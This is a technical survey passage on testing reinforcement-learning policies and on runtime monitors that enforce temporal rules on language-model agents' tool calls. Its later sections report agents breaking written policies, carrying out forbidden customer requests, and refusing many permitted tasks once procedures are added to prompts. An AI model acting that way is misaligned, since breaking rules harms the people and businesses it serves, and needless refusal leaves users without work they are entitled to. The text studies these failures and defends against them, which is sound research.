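Fuzzing is a form of automated testing that usually creates new inputs by altering earlier ones. MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues presented in 2022, applies it to policies as follows:

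1. Draw random start states for a pool. Run the policy from each one, then again from a slightly altered version. The difference in reward is the start's sensitivity.
2. Pick a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and alter it at random.
3. Run the policy from the altered start and record any failure.
4. If the run passes, add the altered start to the pool if it earned less reward than the original or if the run went through an unusual sequence of states.
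5. Repeat from step 2.

MDPFuzz measures how unusual a new state is by fitting a statistical model to the states it has already encountered and calculating their density around the new one.

Mazouni and Gotlieb rebuilt MDPFuzz and compared it with random testing and with a simpler version that has no density model. They gave each method 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven. But the simpler version found at least as many as the full one on every task, and 175% more on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, so the useful guidance seems to come from the reward. The density calculations also more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA.

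The original program also had bugs. In one task, its pool stored the final states of runs instead of their initial states. After Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, the simpler version did better on three of the four original tasks.

Another replication, *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), re-examined a method that uses reinforcement learning to steer driving tests towards failures. The original study had reported that the method beat random search, but the replication found that it did not outperform random test generation under the same settings.

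### Searching for variety

Several fuzzers are designed to find varied failures rather than many similar ones. CureFuzz, a curiosity-driven fuzzer, trains one network to predict another's output for each scenario and treats a large prediction error as a sign that the scenario is new. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs. G-Model trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on normal test inputs and uses it to generate unusual ones.

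*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) divides a policy's possible behaviours into a grid. For Lunar Lander, one axis is where the spacecraft first touches the ground and the other is its vertical speed at that moment. For each cell, the search keeps the starting conditions that led to the lowest reward and alters them to create new tests. The search found up to three times as many failures as random testing in Lunar Lander, 30% more in BipedalWalker and up to 12% more in a taxi task. A variant that ignored reward and looked only for new behaviour found 23% fewer failures than random testing in the taxi task.

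### Starting from a successful run

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022) looked for dangerous states without involving the policy. They used depth-first search to play Super Mario Bros., backtracking after every fatal move until the search completed the level. The places where the search had to backtrack reveal the boundary states on the successful run, from which a wrong move makes failure certain.

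Each test replayed the successful run up to a boundary state and then let the policy play the next 40 steps. Each test was run ten times. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed in 10% of cases, and one with a larger set of moves failed in about 38%. Starting a few steps before or after a boundary state revealed more failures.

These percentages don't describe ordinary play, because the policy might never reach those states on its own. Tappler and colleagues argue that a safe agent should cope with any situation it faces, which is stricter than requiring safety from a given set of starting states. The search took only minutes on a laptop, but the method works only if a search can solve the task.

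### Five fuzzers against random testing

Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing on the same three policies. The car in MountainCar had to climb the hill within 200 steps, the robot in BipedalWalker had to stay upright for 300 steps, and the car in CARLA had to reach its destination within 200 steps without a collision. In 1,000 random tests beforehand, the policies failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of the time, respectively.

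The researchers gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated every experiment five times. They counted a crash only if a more reliable policy succeeded from the same start. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication's findings, and they call the grid method QDFuzz. The table gives the mean number of crashes, with the share of tests that crashed in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
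|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

Random testing came second in MountainCar and BipedalWalker because it spends almost no time choosing its tests. In BipedalWalker, a QDFuzz test was three times as likely to crash as a random one, but random testing ran more than three times as many tests. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard so many starting states that their searches ended early, within four hours in MountainCar and eight in BipedalWalker.

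In CARLA, the simulation takes most of the time, so every method ran roughly 2,000 tests. Choosing tests well mattered more, and random testing fell to fourth place. The order is uncertain, however, because the results varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean for MDPFuzz and 68% for QDFuzz.

These gains are far smaller than those from Uesato and colleagues' guided search, but the agents in Uesato's study failed much less often. When a policy fails 7.2% of random tests, no method can find failures more than about 14 times as often as random testing does. The comparison therefore doesn't show that random testing would do as well at finding rare failures.

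The number of crashes is also a poor measure of the number of faults. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if either the start or the run differed, however slightly. They then grouped similar crashes into clusters, once by start and once by behaviour, and used the mean number of clusters to measure variety.

| Method | BipedalWalker, starts | BipedalWalker, behaviours | CARLA, starts | CARLA, behaviours |
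|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In MountainCar, every method had two clusters of behaviours and between 2 and 2.8 clusters of starts.

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA, but they fell into only two clusters of behaviours, while random testing's 157 crashes fell into about six. SeqDivFuzz's results in BipedalWalker show that varied starting conditions did not guarantee varied failures. The starting conditions that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend combining a fast fuzzer, such as MDPFuzz, with one designed to find varied failures, such as QDFuzz.

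### Retraining on the crashes

For each method, Kang and colleagues also retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes that method had found, mixed with normal experience. They then ran the same method on the retrained policy for another 12 hours and repeated the 1,000 random tests, 16 of which the original policy had failed.

| Source of the crashes | Crashes before | Crashes after | Random tests failed after |
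|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 | 4,044 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | 13 |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 | 1,414 | 19 |
| G-Model | 773 | 664 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 17 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | 16 |

Retraining the policy on QDFuzz's crashes repaired 12 failures in random tests but introduced 15, raising the total from 16 to 19. MDPFuzz also found 31% more crashes in the retrained policy than in the original. QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer, which makes this retraining look like the best repair if QDFuzz is the only test used.

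Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes produced a policy in which all six methods found fewer crashes, with reductions of 2% to 80%. Even that policy failed as many random tests as before. Differences of a few failures in 1,000 may be due to chance, but finding fewer crashes with the same fuzzer that supplied the retraining data is weak evidence that the policy is safer. Other methods and fresh random starts give a better check of the repair.

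### When a campaign finds nothing

After n random runs without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the policy's failure rate in runs drawn the same way. A guided search gives no such bound, because it chooses each start based on earlier results. If it finds no failures, the tester knows only that this particular search missed any faults that exist.

When a search finds no faults, how reassuring that is depends on how likely it was to find one. A tester can get some idea of this by running the search on a policy with a known fault, such as an earlier version from training, but a search that finds that fault may still miss others. In Lunar Lander, Mazouni and Gotlieb tested four million evenly spaced starts and found that about 0.5% failed, with failures densely clustered in some regions. They expected the fuzzers to concentrate on those regions, but the fuzzers did no better than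 random testing.

Coverage measures describe how much the tests have explored. They may count the states visited, the cells filled in a grid of behaviours, or the units activated in the policy's network. Tappler and colleagues caution that researchers have raised doubts about counting active units.

In the corridor, testing all five start cells is a proof, but full coverage is seldom possible. In the version of BipedalWalker that Mazouni and colleagues used, each of the 15 terrain numbers has four possible values, so there are about a billion possible courses. Even 444,764 random tests, the number that Kang and colleagues ran in 12 hours, would cover at most 0.04% of them. With continuous states, the tester has to divide the space into regions, and a successful run from one point in a region does not show that the rest of it is safe. Coverage is more useful for revealing gaps in the tests.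 If no test run of a driving policy meets a red light, the tests don't show whether the policy stops at one.

### Testing the decisions that matter most

Coverage usually gives every state equal weight, although in many states the policy's choice hardly affects safety. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use a model of the environment to find the states where it does:

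1. For each state, calculate the highest and lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could have.
2. If the lowest probability meets the requirement, mark the state as safe. If the highest falls short, mark it as unsafe.
3. Rank the states by how much the choice of action changes the highest probability.
4. Ask the policy what it does in the top-ranked states, and remove the other actions there from the model.
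5. Repeat until the two probabilities nearly agree in every state.

Take the property of never entering the pit in the corridor. The only cell from which a single move can make safety impossible is cell 1, where a step left leads into the pit. The tester asks what policy A does there and learns that it steps right. No path to the pit now remains, even if the policy made the worst possible choice everywhere else. One query has proved the property for all five start cells. (It doesn't show whether the policy reaches the goal.)

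Pranger and colleagues tried the method on a small 196-state grid with lava and slippery tiles. After 33 queries to a trained policy, the method had proved 145 states safe and the other 51 unsafe. When they chose the states at random and kept the same calculations, they had to query almost all of them. In a drone task with about 25,500 states, the method found avoidable risks in two policies that their designers had built to be safe. In the strongest wind, the policy was unsafe in 775 states from which a better policy could have met the safety requirement.

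Reducing the number of queries helps most when each one is slow, as with the language models that took hours to check on Frozen Lake. But like model checking, the method needs a complete model of the environment, so it can't replace fuzzing in a simulator like CARLA. Large environment models are also a problem. For a skiing game with 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranking states and tested only a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the result was no longer a proof, because an untested state in a group might be unsafe.

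## Deciding whether a failure is the policy's fault

A fuzzer may start a simulated car two metres from a wall at motorway speed. Every policy crashes from there, so the crash isn't evidence of a fault in the policy being tested. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) searched for ways to avoid the failures they had found in Lunar Lander and concluded that at least half were unavoidable. If the start set contains a state from which failure is unavoidable, no policy can have the property, and the tester should correct the start set instead of the policy.

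Separating avoidable failures from unavoidable ones is a test-oracle problem. An oracle can detect a car crash from the run alone, but deciding whether the policy was to blame also requires determining whether another policy could have avoided the crash. That is usually unknown, since developers tend to train a policy because they can't compute the best one.

### Bugs and faults

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) proposes calling a state a bug only if some other policy does better from that state. Depending on the purpose of the test, "better" can mean, for example, reaching the goal or reaching it at lower cost.

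Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, applied this idea to safety. In their models, each action has a list of possible outcomes without probabilities. A policy is safe in a state if it avoids danger whatever the outcomes, and a state is safe if at least one policy is safe in it. Any other state is hopeless, in the sense that no policy can guarantee safety from there. This gives two definitions:

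- A bug is a safe state in which the tested policy is not safe.
- A fault is a decision, made in a safe state, that has at least one hopeless outcome.

Their example is a car that accelerates towards a wall. Suppose that at each step the car can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. Braking as hard as possible from speed v takes (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, so a state is safe if at least that many cells are free between the car and the wall.

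| Free cells ahead | Speed | Cells needed to stop | Policy's decision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | speed up to 3 | bug |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | speed up to 4 | bug, and the decision is a fault |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | slow to 3 | hopeless |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | slow to 2, and crash | hopeless |

Only one decision is the fault, but every state up to it is a bug, including any from before the car turned the last corner. Retraining the policy on its last two decisions would achieve nothing, because the car is already braking as hard as it can when it crashes. VESPA goes back ten actions from a violation before retraining, which is in effect a guess at where the fault lies.

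If each action has only one outcome, a failing run that starts in a safe state contains exactly one fault, because no action leads from a hopeless state back to a safe one. If actions can have several outcomes, a lucky outcome can lead from a hopeless state back to a safe one, and the policy can then commit another fault.

These definitions consider only the worst case. If the brakes can fail at any step, however rarely, no policy can guarantee that a moving car will stop. Every state in the table then becomes hopeless, and the only possible fault is the decision to start driving. Eniser and colleagues instead call a state a bug if the policy is more likely to fail from it than the best possible policy. By that standard, speeding up to 4 is still the policy's fault, but the tester has to estimate how often the policy fails.

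Some bugs cannot be traced to a fault, meaning a single decision that makes success impossible. In the corridor, policy A never reaches the goal from cells 1 and 2 although policy B does, so both cells are bugs for the property of reaching the goal. But the goal remains reachable throughout, so no decision is a fault. Adding a deadline creates a fault, though not a very informative one. If the agent starts in cell 2 and has ten steps, its ninth move makes it too late to reach the goal, but that move is the same step left it has already taken four times.

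### Searching for a safe alternative

Jain and colleagues find faults in three stages:

1. Find a run that ends in danger. When an action has several outcomes, the sampling favours those that look closer to danger.
2. Take states from that run and search for a policy that is safe from them.
3. Work backwards from the end of the run, and report each decision that leads from a safe state to a hopeless one.

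The paper's most effective search, TarjanSafe, is depth-first. It tries the actions in a state one at a time and examines every outcome of each action in the same way. It rejects an action if any outcome is hopeless, and marks a state as hopeless once it has rejected every action there. A return to a state already on the path counts in favour of safety, because a run that circles forever without meeting danger is safe. In the earlier check of whether a policy reaches the goal, such a return was a counterexample.

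In the car example, working backwards shows that the last two states are hopeless. When the car has 7 free cells and speed 3, the search finds that it can brake to a standstill with 4 cells to spare and stay there, so that state is safe and the decision to speed up is a fault. The search stores its results, so it doesn't have to examine the later states again.

The tester can also limit how many times the alternative policy may differ from the tested one during a run. If one difference is enough to avoid the failure, the bug may be easy to repair. But a difference inside a cycle counts each time the cycle repeats. For example, if the alternative stays at a standstill where the tested policy would drive off again, every step adds a difference, and the total eventually exceeds any limit.

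Jain and colleagues tested neural policies on planning puzzles, on control tasks such as CartPole, and on a truck that must not drive off the end of a line. For almost all states, TarjanSafe decided within a fraction of a second whether the state was safe. It found a fault in 86% of the failing runs, and nearly always only one per run. Any failing run that contains a safe state also contains a fault, so the remaining runs must have been either unsafe from the start or too hard for the search.

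LRTDP, an older algorithm for Markov decision processes, was usually slower, although it did slightly better on the hardest proofs that a state is hopeless. Value iteration, which first builds the whole state space, almost always exceeded the 12 GB memory limit. Limiting the search to one or two differences from the policy didn't confirm bugs any faster and missed many of them, partly because safe alternatives often depend on cycles.

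TarjanSafe is not guaranteed to be fast. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) constructs a family of small worlds in which TarjanSafe has to follow every path separately. With 20 layers, such a world has 42 states but over a million paths. The paper's replacement algorithm, iPI, starts with one candidate policy, looks for hopeless states that the policy can reach, and changes the policy only where necessary. Its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the state space. iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier tasks and exponentially faster at confirming safe states in a version of Flappy Bird.

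These searches are fast partly because the alternative only has to avoid danger, not complete the task. A truck that never moves is safe, so the oracle may blame a policy for a risk it could have avoided only by giving up the delivery. Jain and colleagues intend the test to cover safety alone. A user who also wants the task completed needs a stricter search, which may take much longer. The method also requires a complete model of the environment, as model checking does.

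### A second policy as the oracle

Running another policy from the same state takes less computation. If that policy succeeds, the failure was avoidable. If it fails too, the tester learns little, because both policies may have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues used this method to decide which crashes to count.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy with versions of it saved during training, so it needs no additional training. It also lets a run switch between policies, which can prove a bug even if every policy fails on its own. Suppose another corridor policy jumps from cell 1 to cell 3 but then shuttles between cells 3 and 4. Neither this new policy nor policy A reaches the goal from cell 1. But if the new policy makes the first move and policy A takes over in cell 3, the run succeeds, so cell 1 is a bug in both.

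On planning problems, these comparisons were competitive with the best existing oracles, and combining them with other oracles worked even better. But saved versions share a training history, so they may all fail in a situation it did not include.

Bug counts can also help developers decide which version of a policy to keep. The last version isn't always especially safe, as Uesato and colleagues found with their humanoid. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) used testing to choose between versions during and after training, and report that this produced good policies more reliably.

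### Comparing easier and harder tasks

When software testers don't know a program's correct output, they can check a metamorphic relation, which specifies how two outputs must be related if their inputs are related in a certain way. For example, a tester may not know the factorial of 30, but the program's answer for 31 must be 31 times its answer for 30.

Eniser and colleagues tested policies by comparing how they do on an easier and a harder version of the same task. In their Highway game, a car has to pass slower and faster traffic on a two-lane road. Removing one of the other cars makes the task easier, because the same driving decisions still avoid the remaining cars. If the policy succeeds with the extra car but crashes without it, the crash was avoidable.

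The argument also works with probabilities. Let P(s) be the tested policy's probability of failure from state s, and P*(s) the lowest probability any policy could achieve. If t is an easier version of s, then P*(t) ≤ P*(s). If the policy nevertheless fails more often from t, then

P(t) > P(s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

so t is a bug, and the tester never has to calculate P*.

In Highway, the researchers could also compute the exact number of bugs among the test states. Their oracle found an average of 553 of the 589, or 94%. For each state, it tried up to 500 harder versions and estimated each failure probability from 50 runs. A faster variant fixes the random seed and compares single runs. It can wrongly report a bug when the policy took a sensible risk that happened to fail with that seed, but in Lunar Lander 98% of its results matched those of the slower test.

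The changes have to be small, because the policy will probably also fail on a much harder version, and then the comparison can't show whether the original failure was the policy's fault. For the same reason, the oracle misses any bug where the policy also fails on all the harder versions tried, so a policy that crashes every time satisfies the relation. Gross and colleagues say in their description of Gimitest that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

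The relation itself can also be wrong. In Highway, the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. If they reacted to each other, removing one could make the others behave differently, and the task might not become easier.

For planning problems, a program can derive the relations automatically. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) calculates a number D for a pair of states s and t, such that the shortest plan from t is guaranteed to be at least D steps shorter than the shortest plan from s. Suppose D is 3 and the policy takes 10 steps from s. Then there is a plan from t with at most 7 steps, so if the policy takes 9, t is a bug. D can also be negative. If D is −2, there is a plan from t with at most 12 steps, so t is a bug if the policy takes 15.

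The table compares several oracles on neural policies, giving the percentage of test states that each oracle proved to be bugs. One oracle runs the policy on up to ten slightly changed versions of a test state. Another stores the shortest plan length known for each state and uses D to improve the values for other states.

| Type of problem | Search for a better plan | Changed states | Stored plan lengths | Stored lengths and search combined |
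|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 84.1 | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.1 |
| Satellite | 54.5 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Transport | 35.3 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 35.4 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| Floortile | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

Comparisons alone missed many bugs that a search found, most of all in Storage and Floortile. But comparing stored plan lengths usually revealed bugs sooner than the more thorough searches did. A plan that is merely longer than necessary also counts as a bug, so the high percentage for Gripper doesn't mean that the policy usually failed to reach the goal.

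A tester can also enforce such relations and see whether the policy improves. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract rules from a trained policy, such as when Pac-Man goes north towards a pellet, and use the game's symmetries to extend each rule to other directions. If enforcing an extended rule raises the reward, the policy had not learned to apply its own rule everywhere. The researchers found weaknesses this way in eleven environments. The verdict depends on average reward, so the method can overlook a weakness that rarely matters.

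### Relations proved for whole ranges of inputs

Each comparison of two runs covers only one pair of starting points. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) instead try to prove relations for every input in a range. For example, Pensieve, the network that chooses the resolution of streamed video, should not switch to a much lower resolution if the measured connection speed rises slightly and nothing else changes. This is a monotonicity property, meaning that raising an input may move the output in only one direction.

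The tool diffRL gives a solver two copies of the network, one with the original input and one with the slightly higher speed. Pensieve has six resolution levels, and the property forbids a drop of three or more. Six pairs of choices would violate it, such as the highest level in the first copy and the lowest in the second. For each pair, the solver looks for an input that produces both choices. If no such input exists for any pair, the property holds throughout the range.

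When each input could vary over 60% or 80% of its normal range, the solvers resolved most of these questions within the ten-minute limit, but many more timed out over the full range. Pensieve has 19 inputs besides the six that list the available resolutions, so if all 19 vary, 80% of each range covers only about 1.4% of the possible combinations.

Smaller networks were easier to check. Cutting Pensieve from about 103,000 parameters to 27,000 hardly changed its reward during training but left about 45% fewer questions unanswered. Some questions with a proof for one saved version had a counterexample in a later one, so training didn't improve the property steadily.

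The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, a network that divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users. When there was almost no traffic, changing its inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 units to 29.

A violation like this shows that at least one of the two decisions is poor, but not which one. A proof covers single decisions, not whole runs. Zangooei and colleagues also point out that a network passes trivially if it ignores its inputs and always makes the same choice. The proofs are therefore useful mainly for policies that already perform well.

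### Test suites for other policies

Finding failures and confirming that they are avoidable takes a lot of computation, so it would help if the resulting tests also worked for other policies. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with four simplified Atari games. They used the fuzzer MDPFuzz to collect at least 20,000 failures of one strong policy in each game, where a failure meant losing within ten steps. They made two test suites from these failures, one of which was based on that policy's failures alone. For the other, they ran 15 policies on every test, kept the tests that at least one policy passed, and preferred those that most policies failed.

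The table shows how 20 other policies did on the two suites. The last column gives the share of tests in the single-policy suite that at least one of the researchers' policies could pass.

| Game | Failure rate, one-policy suite | Increase with 15 policies, percentage points | Tests confirmed as passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42.1% | about 5 | 74.3% |
| Breakout | 23.5% | about 17 | 62.6% |
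| Seaquest | 49.8% | about 11 | 89.0% |
| Space Invaders | 87.7% | about 6 | 38.3% |

Tests built from one policy only partly carry over to other policies, and they carry over least in Breakout. Using several policies to choose the tests helps, but each additional policy helps less than the one before. The high failure rate in Space Invaders is hard to interpret because Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the unconfirmed tests are impossible to pass.

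All the policies came from the same training program and had similar scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tests would work on agents trained differently. The selection rule also discards any test that all 15 policies fail. Some of those tests are impossible to pass, but others may expose a weakness the policies all share. For example, a suite chosen using only successive versions of KataGo could have left out positions with circular groups that every version lost. Adding even one very different player, such as a human, could keep those positions in the suite.

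## Rules over whole runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a request to a tool, such as a customer database or a payment system, reads the result and chooses its next step. The policy is the model together with the program that runs this loop.

Most of the earlier methods don't work for a language-model agent. Its state includes the whole conversation up to that point, so there are too many states to list. Nobody has written a model of the environment, which may include customers, websites and company records. The agent may also act differently when it receives the same request again. Exhaustive checks of language models have therefore covered only small worlds such as Frozen Lake.

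A tester can still record the agent's tool calls. Each call has a name, arguments and a result, so a run becomes a sequence of structured events that a program can check against a rule. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) justify this approach in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* by pointing out that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls. Rules about tool calls don't cover harm done by words alone, such as bad advice to a customer.

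### Rules that single-call checks miss

If a shop's agent may refund at most $42, a program that looks at one call at a time can enforce the limit, because a $50 refund is wrong whatever came before it. It can't enforce "refund only after a policy check", because that rule depends on the order of the calls. The runs "look up order, check policy, refund" and "look up order, refund, check policy" contain the same three calls, but only the first follows the rule.

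| Rule | Formula | A run that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only after a policy check | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund | look up, refund, check |
| At most two transfers | G (transfers so far ≤ 2) | transfer, transfer, transfer |
| No edits after the audit | G (audit → G ¬edit) | edit, audit, edit |

Xiao and colleagues wrote a violating run for each of several such rules, using only calls that also occur in a run that follows the rule. Checking each call on its own misses all of these violations. Their tool, ContrAgent, flagged all the violating runs and none of the correct ones.

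### The refund rule, step by step

The refund formula uses LTLf, a temporal logic for finite runs. Its first half requires the agent to check the refund policy and to issue no refund before that check. The second half also allows runs with no refund. Without the second half, a run in which the customer only asks about a delivery would fail because the agent never checked the policy.

The automaton for this formula has three states, "locked", "unlocked" and "violated". From "locked", a policy check moves it to "unlocked" and a refund moves it to "violated". It never leaves either of those two states.

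| Step | Tool call | State after the call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | locked |
| 1 | look up order | locked |
| 2 | refund | violated |
| 3 | check policy | violated |

The policy check at step 3 comes too late. If the agent had checked before refunding, the automaton would have ended in "unlocked". A run that ends in "locked" also passes, because it contains no refund.

ContrAgent can apply the automaton to a recorded run or use it to block calls during a run. To block calls, it examines each one before the tool executes it. It rejects the refund at step 2, leaves the automaton in "locked" and tells the agent to check the policy first. The agent can then try again.

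Blocking can't enforce every rule. "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", or G (refund → F confirm), is a liveness property. The agent can't break this rule while the run continues, because it may still send the confirmation. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the confirmation never comes.

The refund formula is also weaker than it looks. One policy check unlocks every later refund, including refunds on other orders, and the formula ignores the result of the check. Another of Xiao and colleagues' rules has a similar gap. It is meant to require a new confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted content. But its formula has the same form as the refund formula and never mentions the reading, so a confirmation given beforehand satisfies it. A closer translation would be

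G (read → ((¬send U confirm) ∨ G ¬send))

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, write rules in a richer language that can compare arguments, results and stored data. In their tool, Agent-C, a rule can let the agent open an order only if it has already looked up a customer successfully and the order belongs to that customer.

### Enforcing rules during a run

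Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others. The test used 40 tasks per field, and the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
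| Procedure added to the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Adding the procedure to the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks. It completed 87% of permitted tasks when there were one or two rules, but only 18% when there were ten or more. ContrAgent avoided most of this loss because it blocks a call only when the call breaks a rule. With a weaker model, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 68% of permitted ones.

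The 98% may not carry over to other runs. When Xiao and colleagues applied the same rules to recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the rules caught about 75% of the unsafe runs, and 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the misses to requirements the rules didn't cover. The rules wrongly flagged less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

Agent-C checks a call while the language model is still producing it. It translates the rules and the run so far into logic, then uses a solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open models, it can resume from an earlier point in the text. With commercial models, it has to request the whole call again.

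Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent handles shop orders or flight bookings under a written policy. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the rules, without Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, with Agent-C |
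|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the rules. This was expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C allows keeps the run within the rules as written. Agents also completed more tasks with Agent-C, which is a more informative result. The increase was largest for Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models, and small for the other two.

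The researchers also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in about five of them without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C's checks made ordinary tasks take 44% longer with Qwen3-32B.

### What blocking costs

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which also used τ-bench, had a much less encouraging result. According to the survey by Dantas and colleagues, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. The study tested two small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the version with the strictest checks, the same model also acted as a verifier, which received the policy rules and could reject any proposed call.

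| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely even without the verifier, so blocking didn't cause the low figures. Blocking also hardly changed the number of completed tasks. In most completed tasks, the agent reached the right final result but broke at least one rule on the way. The clearest drawback was the extra computation, since the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

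The 94% comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. The paper describes it in one place as a share of proposed calls and in another as a share of runs. If it is a share of calls, many runs could still be unsafe, because a single missed call makes a run unsafe. For example, if an agent proposed ten forbidden calls and the verifier had a 94% chance of catching each, the verifier would catch all ten only 54% of the time.

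Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but most of the low recovery rate seems to reflect these agents' low success rate overall. Runs with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on this single study and needs independent replication. In Agent-C's results on the same benchmark, by contrast, enforcement increased the share of tasks completed within the rules for every model. The two studies used different models and audited different rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Sah and colleagues themselves note that larger models might recover better.

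### Agents in simulated homes

Tool calls can also control a robot. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, tested language models on household tasks with rules such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off". They checked safety at three levels:

1. The model translates each rule from English into temporal logic, and a program tests whether the result is equivalent to a reference formula.
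2. The model writes a plan, and a program checks the plan against the rules.
3. The model chooses detailed actions, a simulator carries them out, and a program checks the resulting runs.

| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans both successful and safe | Runs successful | Runs both successful and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 86.9% | 67.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.7% | 60.2% | 41.2% |
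| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 84.6% | 55.3% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 88.8% | 54.7% | 15.0% |

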